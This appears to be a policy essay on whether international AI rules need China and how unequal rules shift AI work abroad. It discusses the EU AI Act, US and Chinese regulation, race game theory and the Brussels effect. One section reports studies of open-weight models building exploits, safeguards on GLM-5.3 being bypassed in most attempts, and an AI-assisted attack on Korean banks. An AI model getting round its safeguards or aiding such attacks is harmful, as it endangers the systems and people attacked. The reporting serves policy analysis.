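# Including China in international AI regulation: the case for global coordination and the problem of regulatory arbitrage

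## What do international AI regulation and regulatory arbitrage mean?

International AI regulation consists of the laws, standards, treaties and political promises governments use to try to govern artificial intelligence across borders. No single body makes them. Most rules that courts can enforce come from national governments, American states and the European Union, while agreements between countries have mostly been statements of intent.

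China's part in international AI regulation is disputed, largely because it is such a large AI developer. The United States produced 64.5% of the "notable" AI models of 2024 and China produced 24.2%, according to figures reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a summit in 2023. A model counts as notable if it passes one of several tests, such as a record benchmark score or a training cost above $1 million, so the figures measure output and don't show which country has the best model. Rules that excluded China would miss about a quarter of that output. Some people also fear regulatory arbitrage, in which strict rules in one place push AI work towards places with lighter ones.

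### Kinds of rule

A rule's effectiveness depends on whom it binds and who can punish a breach. A government makes domestic law for the territory it controls, and its own courts and regulators enforce it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for developers of the most powerful models. All three laws cover transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' written plans for managing models' dangerous abilities.

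A market-access rule is a domestic law that applies to anyone who sells a product in a country, wherever they made it. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains.

Technical standards are specifications for how to build, test or manage a product. Engineers and companies write most of them in standards bodies, and following them is usually voluntary. The AI Act gives some of them legal weight. If a high-risk system conforms to a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, the Act presumes that the system meets the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, the two European standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October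 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management in organisations that provide AI.

Governments also make non-binding declarations, which put a shared view on record. A government that ignores one risks little more than embarrassment. In the Bletchley Declaration, which followed the first AI Safety Summit in England in 2023, governments agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The declaration placed no obligations on companies, but the summit gave the mandate for the *International AI Safety Report*, its one lasting product.

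A binding treaty creates duties in international law only for the states that ratify it, and those states still need domestic law or practice to carry out the duties. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. This treaty, known as the Framework Convention, is meant to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

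Someone who calls for international regulation of AI could mean any of these, and they require very different things of a government. Beijing or Washington would give up a great deal by letting foreign inspectors into a data centre under a treaty, but almost nothing by signing a declaration.

### The technology that the rules aim at

Most of the argument about China concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Lawmakers have difficulty deciding which models should count. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by what systems can do and deliberately sets no threshold for a model's size or for the compute (computing power) used to train it. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, did set a compute threshold for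 one category. It presumed that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is easier for regulators to check than a definition based on ability, but it is also easier for developers to stay just below.

Developers also release their models in different ways. Some keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others release an open-weight model, which means they publish its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it. Once people in several countries have downloaded the file, the developer has no practical way to take it back.

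Export controls apply earlier in the AI supply chain. An export control is a legal limit on selling or supplying a technology to certain countries or users. The best-known AI example is the US restriction on sales of advanced AI chips to China, introduced in October 2022. It was meant to limit China's compute, but it set no safety standard for the models that Chinese developers train.

### Arbitrage and its neighbours

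Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how to carry out an activity so that looser rules apply to it. Bengio and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which firms relocate to avoid stricter rules. But a firm can also do it without moving its head office. If a country requires an outside audit before anyone trains a model with more than a certain amount of compute, a company there could train the model in a data centre rented abroad. It could also stop training just short of the threshold and get the remaining improvement by other means.

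Regulatory arbitrage is legal, unlike evasion. A trader who smuggles chips past an export control is evading it, while a company that rents the same chips in a third country is engaging in arbitrage if the control does not cover rentals.

Cases of regulatory arbitrage are hard to count because they are defined partly by a company's motive for moving. AI companies also open offices and data centres abroad for cheap electricity, for staff, or to be near customers. From outside, such a move can look the same as one made to avoid regulation, and a company has reasons to blame regulation in public whatever the real cause.

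In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules in turn to attract or keep business. Arbitrage can happen without a race if the stricter government keeps its rules and accepts the lost business, and governments can race without any arbitrage if they loosen their rules for fear of departures that would never have happened. A government may also loosen its rules for unrelated reasons. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI in 2026, the official explanation was partly that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament briefing. Competitive pressure may have contributed, but the delay alone is weak evidence of a race.

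Fragmentation means that countries' rules differ so much that firms must meet several incompatible sets. The same differences can allow one firm to engage in arbitrage and raise another's compliance costs. But rules can differ without being fragmented. If two governments both ask for a published safety plan and prompt accident reports, one set of documents may meet most of both governments' requirements. Problems arise when following one rule means breaking another, or when one regulator doesn't accept tests that another does.

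Within a country, the central government can try to end regulatory arbitrage by overriding local rules. A bipartisan draft in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, would block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). As of December 2026, nobody had formally introduced it. No international legislature could attempt the same thing between countries, so governments have to negotiate.

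The last of these ideas is the externality, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. If a developer in one country releases a model with weak safeguards, and criminals use it to break into a hospital's computers in another, the patients had no say in the safeguards and their government has no authority over the developer. A laboratory that publishes a better way of testing models creates a positive externality, because it helps regulators who paid nothing for the work.

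### Three systems in late 2026

The EU has one broad law, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a class of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed some duties and added bans, as the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The main high-risk rules now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside already regulated products start in August 2028.

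The United States has no comprehensive federal scheme, according to WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes*. In 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order states that it should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* also describes the system as voluntary. Congress has introduced AI bills but passed no general AI law. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Eleven AI bills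 cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Later that month AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). States have regulated AI despite Trump's warning not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive that change, though a federal standard has become possible.

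China has regulated AI one type of service at a time, issuing binding measures on recommendation algorithms, then synthetic media, then generative AI offered to the public. The generative AI measures took effect in August 2023 and cover political content as well as safety. China also has voluntary guidance, including the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Bengio and colleagues list among the new risk-management instruments introduced since January 2025.

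No single ranking of countries from strictest to loosest applies to every AI company. A company that offers a public chatbot in China has to satisfy controls on speech that have no American counterpart. A company that sells recruitment software will face its heaviest duties in Europe once the high-risk rules start. Whether a company can escape to looser rules by moving therefore depends on what it makes.

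### The trade-off in coordinating

Bengio and colleagues describe both the benefits and the drawbacks of international coordination. Developers often build AI systems in one jurisdiction for use in others, so the systems can cause harm in countries that had no part in building them. Without strong coordination, Bengio and colleagues argue, countries find it harder to deal with cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, conflicting national standards, and differences in governments' ability to regulate.

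Qiao and colleagues assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A common rule on incident reporting would have little effect in a country where nobody is responsible for receiving the reports. The figure is rough, because the assessment misses whatever governments do in private and covers a minority of the world's states.

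Bengio and colleagues also identify three drawbacks of international coordination. It limits sovereignty, because a government that has accepted a common rule can no longer freely adapt it to its own institutions and culture. It also reduces experimentation, and it takes time because the countries negotiating have different priorities and values.

The EU's history illustrates the second and third drawbacks. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the final text appeared in July 2024, and the Act will take full effect in August 2028, according to the European Parliament briefing. The process will have taken seven years, even though the member states already share a parliament and a court. If every country had adopted the same high-risk scheme in 2024, they would all have been waiting for the same late standards.

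Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not quantify either side of this trade-off. They leave open where coordination is necessary and what form it should take. The answer probably differs from problem to problem. A school's use of AI to mark exams mostly affects that country's pupils, so its government can decide the rules alone, even if it gets them wrong. A model that helps attackers break into foreign power grids affects people in other countries too. The joint work that Qiao and colleagues propose leans towards such cross-border problems. It includes comparable safety tests, ways to check that developers keep their commitments, shared incident reports, arrangements for AI agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity. Governments could do much of this while keeping different domestic laws. The proposals leave out military AI, which Qiao and colleagues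 excluded from their study and where governments are likely to guard their sovereignty most closely.

### Two separate questions

Whether international rules need China's participation and whether unequal rules cause AI development to move are different questions, though they often come up together in the argument that strict rules in the West simply shift the work to China.

Even if no firm ever relocated, Chinese laboratories would go on building frontier models under Chinese rules, and those models could still harm people in France or Brazil. The case for including China would then rest on these externalities rather than on arbitrage. If firms relocated readily, they might go to the Gulf or to Singapore, or from California to Texas, and an agreement with Beijing would do nothing to stop them.

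China can also gain without any company moving. If strict rules slow an American or European developer, a Chinese competitor may win its customers. People sometimes call this arbitrage too, but no firm has rearranged its business to take advantage of looser rules. Counting relocated companies would not capture this shift in market share.

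## Why would rules on AI need China's participation?

People who want China to take part in international AI rules give four reasons. Harm from AI crosses borders. Chinese companies build models close to the frontier and lead the world in open-weight ones. A country that slows down alone may help its rival. Much of the world may reject rules that China had no part in writing. Each reason rests on different facts, so a person can accept one and doubt the others.

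### Harm that crosses borders

Miranda Gabbott argued in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* (2023) that AI's effects will spread across national borders and that nations cannot govern it one by one. Connor Horsfall applied the point to China in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, published in November 2023. Britain had just invited Chinese officials to the Bletchley summit over some politicians' objections. Horsfall supported the invitation because he thought nobody could solve global problems of this kind without China's "buy-in".

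Some cross-border harms can be prevented without China's participation, though. If a Chinese company sells a faulty diagnostic program to French hospitals, France can ban it with a market-access rule without Beijing's help. The case for including China is much stronger when the harm doesn't depend on a sale, as when a criminal in a third country uses a downloaded Chinese model to attack a French hospital. How often that could happen depends on how capable Chinese models are.

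### The gap between American and Chinese models

In October 2026 the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth in the world on one general index, three points behind the best American model. 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, took these figures from Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. Other comparisons of scores are similar. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in spring 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3%.

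A gap of three points is hard to interpret, since even a small difference in score can take months of work to close. Many testers therefore look for the American model that a new Chinese model matches and count the months between the two releases. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, a lag of about six months. In April, CAISI had put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

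The lag is shorter for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities matched those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Similarly, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

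The gap could widen again. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An anonymous source attributed the delay partly to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

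A twelve-month gap would weaken the case for including China but not remove it. Safety depends on when Chinese models reach a dangerous level of ability, and a longer lag only postpones that date. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

### Open-weight models in cyberattacks

The preparation time for one important ability was about five months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete exploits (programs that break into a system through a flaw in its software) without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. By September Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this model could build complete exploits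 too. In simulated tests, they used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in such a finding. But CAISI tested GLM-5.3 separately and judged it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Z.ai was also worried enough about the model to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is short, but by delaying a release for safety, Z.ai has already accepted the principle behind a rule on releases.

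A model can be useful to an attacker even if it lags behind the frontier. American and British government testers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems, of which there are a great many.

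Price matters too, because an attacker can run a cheap model many times. On the same simulated network, one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

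In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The attacks come close to supporting the argument for cross-border rules, because South Korea could hardly have kept the model out by regulating sales. But nobody has established whether the attacks would have failed with a different model, or with none.

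The two committees draw a different lesson from such evidence than Horsfall would. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models are cheap and easy to adapt and no American model competes at that price. They mainly recommend building an American alternative, tracking where Chinese models are running, strengthening defences and working with allies. An agreement with China could slow or stop the release of future models, but it could not recall GLM-5.3.

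### Which risks need every developer

The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) offers a way to decide whose participation a rule needs. Some goods that benefit every country depend on the weakest effort. Smallpox could return from any country that still had it, so eradication required every country to succeed. Other goods depend on the best single effort, such as deflecting an asteroid, where one country's success protects everyone. Still others depend on the total effort, as with greenhouse gas emissions, where each country's cuts help a little but no one country's cuts are enough.

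Barrett's distinction applies well to AI, though he was not writing about it. Once several developers have models with a dangerous ability, keeping that ability from criminals depends on whichever developer makes the weakest effort. If nine withhold their model weights and the tenth publishes, the ability is available to everybody. A rule on such releases therefore has to cover every developer that can build such a model. It would need far fewer participants than a rule covering every country, but in 2026 they would include the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

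Finding and repairing software flaws depends largely on the best single effort. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and a repair protects any user who installs it, Chinese or American. Similarly, one good laboratory is enough to invent a better safety test. China's absence does little harm in these cases unless the best laboratory is Chinese.

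The volume of AI-written fraud and the number of accidents that regulators can learn from both depend on countries' combined effort. China's participation would help in proportion to its large share of AI development, but an agreement without China would still achieve something.

A risk can also move from one of Barrett's groups to another. In April 2026 Anthropic alone could keep the public from using a model with Mythos Preview's abilities. By September that protection depended on the least careful developer capable of building such a model. A rule that needs one company's consent may therefore need Beijing's a year later.

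### A race between two developers

A small game with invented numbers illustrates the argument that restraint rewards the rival. An American and a Chinese developer each choose to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each earns 5. If only one is fast, it earns 8 and the careful one earns 2. Each fast developer adds a 10% chance of a disaster in which both lose L.

Suppose L is 20. One fast developer then creates an expected loss of 2 for each of them, and two create an expected loss of 4. Subtracting those losses gives these payoffs, with the American developer's first:

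| | Chinese developer careful | Chinese developer fast |
|---|---|---|
| **American developer careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **American developer fast** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its Chinese rival is careful, the American developer gets 6 by going fast and 5 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, the American developer gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is therefore better for it in either case. The Chinese developer faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if an agreement bound them both to be careful.

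A rule that binds only the American developer leaves it with 0 and gives its rival 6. Companies use this reasoning to oppose regulation altogether. Gabbott recounts that Mark Zuckerberg told a Senate hearing in 2018 that some privacy requirements for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. But the one-sided rule also halves the chance of disaster, from 20% to 10%. A country such as Brazil would prefer that rule to none if it had no developer in the race but would still suffer from the disaster.

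The result depends on L, the amount a developer would itself lose in a disaster. By racing, a developer gains 3 but loses a tenth of L, so if L is above 30, each developer is careful without any agreement. Because L excludes everyone else's losses, both developers would still race if a disaster meant a loss of 20 for each of them and 500 for the rest of the world. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both the United States and China have expressed concern about AI's risks, but the outcome would change only if each side believed that its own losses would outweigh what it could gain by racing.

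Barrett's distinction between total effort and weakest effort also changes the game. In the version above, risk depends on total effort because each fast developer adds to it. If it depends instead on the weakest effort, the chance of disaster might be 20% whether one developer is fast or both are. Racing alone then brings 4, less than the 5 from being careful together, while being careful alone brings minus 2. Each developer's best choice is to match the other, so an agreement would hold by itself as long as each side trusted the other to keep it. China's participation matters most for risks of this kind, and it may also be easier to sustain.

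### What the game leaves out

The two developers start from equal positions, choose only once and know the size of the risk. Real developers choose repeatedly, so one can respond later to the other's recklessness, and they can reduce risk by degrees. There are also more than two of them. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a researcher on the readiness study of 24 countries, told Gabbott, "If there is a race, it's between U.S. tech companies." An American law could bind all of those companies without China's help.

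The Chinese government may be competing for a different prize. The analyst Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress in April 2026, says its goal is to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors rather than to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. If he is right, a few months' lead at the frontier is worth less to Beijing than the 8 it is assigned in the game. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI, so the lead probably still has some value.

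Chinese developers learn from American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese models (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). For this reason, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) asks how far behind Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. It separates what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other American sources. If much of their progress comes from American sources, a slowdown by American companies would slow Chinese progress too.

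That possibility can reverse the game's conclusion. Suppose the Chinese developer earns only 6 by racing alone, because it has fewer new American models to copy, and the careful American developer keeps 4. With L at 20, the Chinese developer would get 4 from racing alone, after subtracting the expected loss, and 5 from being careful. A rule that bound only the American developer would then lead both to be careful. Nobody knows whether Chinese developers depend on American models that heavily. Z.ai's delay is some evidence that they do, but in the same month the company released another model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

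Beliefs about the other side matter too, since each developer acts on what it expects the other to do. In 2017 a Chinese government plan appeared in English that aimed to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive chairman, took it as a plan to dominate the industry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, later said it meant one global centre among others. Her background gives her reasons to prefer the milder reading, but Gabbott is probably right that few Western readers could check the original.

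### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a richer version of this game, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much safety to add, from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", which is how much it minds losing.

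When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its lead and on the runner-up's enmity, which is how much the runner-up minds losing. The runner-up can win by being less safe than the leader by at least the size of the lead, but this is worth doing only if its enmity is high enough to justify the extra risk. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the safety level is 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead would remove the risk.

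In this model, an agreement with China could reduce danger by making each side less afraid of the other's success, even if neither slowed down. But the model equally supports widening the American lead, which many opponents of an agreement want. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that having more teams can increase the danger, and that better information about abilities can too, because teams that know they are close cut more corners. These results rest on the strict assumptions that the winner takes everything and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Under these assumptions, an agreement that made both sides publish their progress without limiting it could do harm.

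Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, asked when a race needs regulation. In their model, teams that skip safety move faster and save money, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and others may catch and punish them. Over time, teams copy whichever approach is doing better. Whether regulation helps depends on how long the race lasts and how big the risk is. If a team can win soon, regulation helps in a middle range of risk, where everyone would be better off if all teams chose safety but each team does better by skipping it. At higher risks, teams choose safety without regulation, as the developers do in the small game when L is above 30. At low risks, society gains more from speed than it loses in accidents, so safety rules do harm. In a long race, society would under some conditions benefit if teams took more risks than they choose to.

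Han and colleagues found the same pattern with several teams as with two. Neither model uses data from real AI companies, so they can't show that the United States and China are in the dangerous middle range. According to these models, someone who uses the race argument has to believe that the prize for finishing first is large, that the rivals are close, and that the risk is serious but too small, from each developer's point of view, to stop it from racing.

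### Legitimacy outside the West

Even a rule that worked without China might win little support elsewhere. Gabbott argues that a global settlement has to take account of Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, which have had little say in the discussions. She expects poorer countries to suffer the worst of AI's harms, including exploitative data-labelling work. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin made a related case in July 2023 when he called for an international mechanism with "universal participation", according to Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* (2023).

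China's participation alone wouldn't meet Gabbott's condition, because Kenya, for example, would have no more say in a deal between the US and China than in one between the US and the EU. The argument also depends on the claim that governments outside the West would be more willing to follow rules China had helped write. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and countries sometimes adopt rules they had no part in writing. Brookings points out that China's 2021 privacy law borrowed heavily from the EU's data protection law.

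The case for including China is stronger where other countries depend on Chinese technology. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A government whose hospitals and start-ups run on free Chinese models has a practical reason to resist rules that would cut off access to them, and Beijing's agreement might make such rules easier to accept.

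But here the case for legitimacy conflicts with the case for safety. At Bletchley, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for making AI available to the public on "open source terms", as Horsfall reports. For a country that can't afford to train its own models, free access may be the main attraction of any agreement. But free access to weights also made GLM-5.3's hacking ability available to everyone who wanted it. If China joined an agreement that restricted such releases, some of the countries its presence was meant to win over might be the first to object.

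## How can unequal rules move AI development elsewhere?

A stricter rule shifts AI work abroad only if a company can escape the rule by moving something and the move costs less than complying. A company can move its legal seat, staff, training runs, investment or product launches, and some of these cost much more to move than others.

### What a company can move

A company's legal seat, the country where it is incorporated, is often the cheapest thing to move. Lawyers can set up a new parent company abroad within months, though exit taxes or the need for government approval can make the move expensive. Moving the seat achieves little by itself, because most AI rules apply where a company operates or sells.

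Staff are much harder to move. Researchers have families, need visas and can often find another job nearby, so a company that relocates a laboratory may lose the people it wanted to take. Opening a second office abroad and hiring there is easier, and it shifts the work gradually.

Engineers can start a training run remotely in a foreign data centre, so a company that rents its compute can choose a different country for each new model. But few places have enough advanced chips and electricity for the largest runs, and export controls bar some companies from using some of those places. A company that has built its own data centre also can't move it to another country.

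Companies can redirect new investment more easily than they can move what they have already built. A company that dislikes a country's rules can keep its offices there but build its next data centre elsewhere, so the country loses growth even though the company stays. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues instead that investment flows towards regulated markets.

A company can also withhold a product from a country, losing only the sales there. According to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, Meta and Apple have held back their newest AI models from European users, either temporarily or altogether, and have said that the law is unclear. The same engineers still build the same models in the same place, so no development moves, although people sometimes count such delays as AI leaving Europe.

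Finally, a company can avoid a rule by changing its product instead of relocating. *The EU AI Act*, a September 2026 briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the example of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model can acquire many of the stronger one's abilities with much less compute, and the European Commission's guidelines don't count the stronger model's compute towards the new model's total. A capable model could therefore stay below the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk.

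### One firm's choice

Suppose a firm develops its model in country A and earns 100 a year from customers there. Complying with a new rule would cost it 15 a year. Moving development to country B would cost 5 a year, with the expense spread over time.

If the rule covers anyone who develops AI in A, the firm keeps 10 more a year by moving (95 instead of 85), because it can still sell to A from abroad.

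If the rule covers anyone who sells AI in A, the firm pays the 15 wherever its engineers work. Moving would leave it with 80, so it stays. It can avoid the rule only by giving up its customers in A, which is worthwhile only if those customers bring in less than 15 a year.

A country's size therefore matters a great deal for a rule on sales. If A were a tenth as large, the firm might earn 10 there, and the same rule would lead it to withdraw the product. The firm's size matters too, because some compliance costs, such as writing the technical documents, are much the same for a start-up as for Google. An article in ProMarket argues that divergent rules hurt small firms most for this reason, and that only large ones may be able to afford to operate everywhere.

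A firm that stays in A's market must also decide whether to sell its A-compliant version everywhere or keep a second version for other countries. Suppose customers outside A like the compliant version slightly less and would spend 4 less a year on it, and running the extra checks for them would cost 2 a year. Following A's rule in the rest of the world would then cost the firm 6 a year. If a second version would cost 8 a year in separate code, tests and servers, the firm follows A's rule worldwide. If a second version would cost only 3, it keeps both.

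*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) sets out this comparison in full. It includes the extra cost of each additional customer, any sales lost because of the changes, and the cost of duplication. It excludes the one-off cost of learning to comply, since the firm has already paid that to stay in A.

### The race to the bottom

A race to the bottom could start from the same numbers. If A regulates development, the firm gains by leaving unless A cuts the compliance cost from 15 to 5. If B then offers a subsidy worth 3 a year, moving costs the firm only 2, so A would have to cut the compliance cost to 2 as well. Each government has responded sensibly to the other, but A ends up with a much weaker rule than it would have chosen alone.

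This happens only if the rule depends on where the work takes place, moving is cheap, and governments value the business more than the protection they give up. If moving cost 20 a year, A could keep its rule without any international agreement. If A regulated sales instead, firms would have no reason to move, so cutting the cost of compliance would not keep any more of them in A.

Governments can't see a firm's moving costs, though, so a firm that would spend 20 to move has an incentive to say it would spend 5. A government that believes the firm's threat to leave may weaken its rule unnecessarily. A government may also dismiss a real threat because earlier ones were bluffs.

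### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to other parts of the world. The effect is de facto when companies choose to follow EU rules outside the EU, as the firm above does when a second version costs 8, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into their own law.

Bradford argues that the Brussels Effect requires a large market, the capacity to write and enforce good rules, rules stricter than those elsewhere, customers and companies that can't easily leave, and a product that is costly to make in more than one version. Siegmann and Anderljung add that the industry has to be international. The EU's chemicals law changed products around the world because chemical companies sell globally, but its rules for metals had only a local effect because most metal companies sell within one region.

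For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world market, large enough that few big companies would give it up. The cost of keeping two versions depends on the rule. It is high when the rule requires "early forking", a change to something fundamental early in development. If a rule affected the data used to train a model, for example, a company with two versions might have to train twice. A rule that only requires a notice at the start of a chat is easy to apply in one region.

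They therefore expected a de facto effect for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They expected little effect for credit scoring or government systems, which companies tend to build for one country. Nobody can test the main forecast yet, because the high-risk rules don't start until December 2027.

The Act's rule on marking AI-generated content took effect earlier, in August 2026, and companies have responded to it differently. Anthropic complied by putting a statistical pattern into the word choices of its new Claude models. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company did this for users everywhere because it did not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". Slaughter and May note that running separate models for different regions can take a lot of compute. Anthropic also found no effect of the watermark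 on text quality, so by its own account applying the rule everywhere was easier than maintaining a second version. This is a de facto Brussels effect, although it may be temporary, since the company is still looking at other approaches.

OpenAI made the opposite choice. In October 2026 it announced a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only in the EU (Hamamoto, 2026, *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*). Developers who build on its models elsewhere can turn on the watermark for some of those models. In 2024 OpenAI had worried that watermarks could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language, which may have made it less willing to adopt one worldwide. Two companies with similar products responded differently to the same rule, so the rule and the industry probably don't determine by themselves whether the Brussels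 effect occurs.

The de jure effect is harder to trace, because two governments facing similar problems may write similar laws independently. Slaughter and May point to South Korea's AI law and a Brazilian bill, which both sort uses of AI by risk, as the EU does.

### How Article 2 of the AI Act blocks relocation

Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act mostly regulates the sale and use of AI. It applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, and to organisations in the EU that use AI systems. A French company that moved its engineers to Texas but kept selling in France would have the same duties as before.

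A company could avoid such a rule by keeping the AI system abroad and importing only its answers. A bank in Madrid could send loan applications to a contractor in another country, which would score them with its software and return the results. Nobody would have sold or installed an AI system in the EU. Article 2 therefore also covers providers and users in other countries if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Slaughter and May explain that, according to the Act's introductory text, lawmakers added this partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and receiving the output back.

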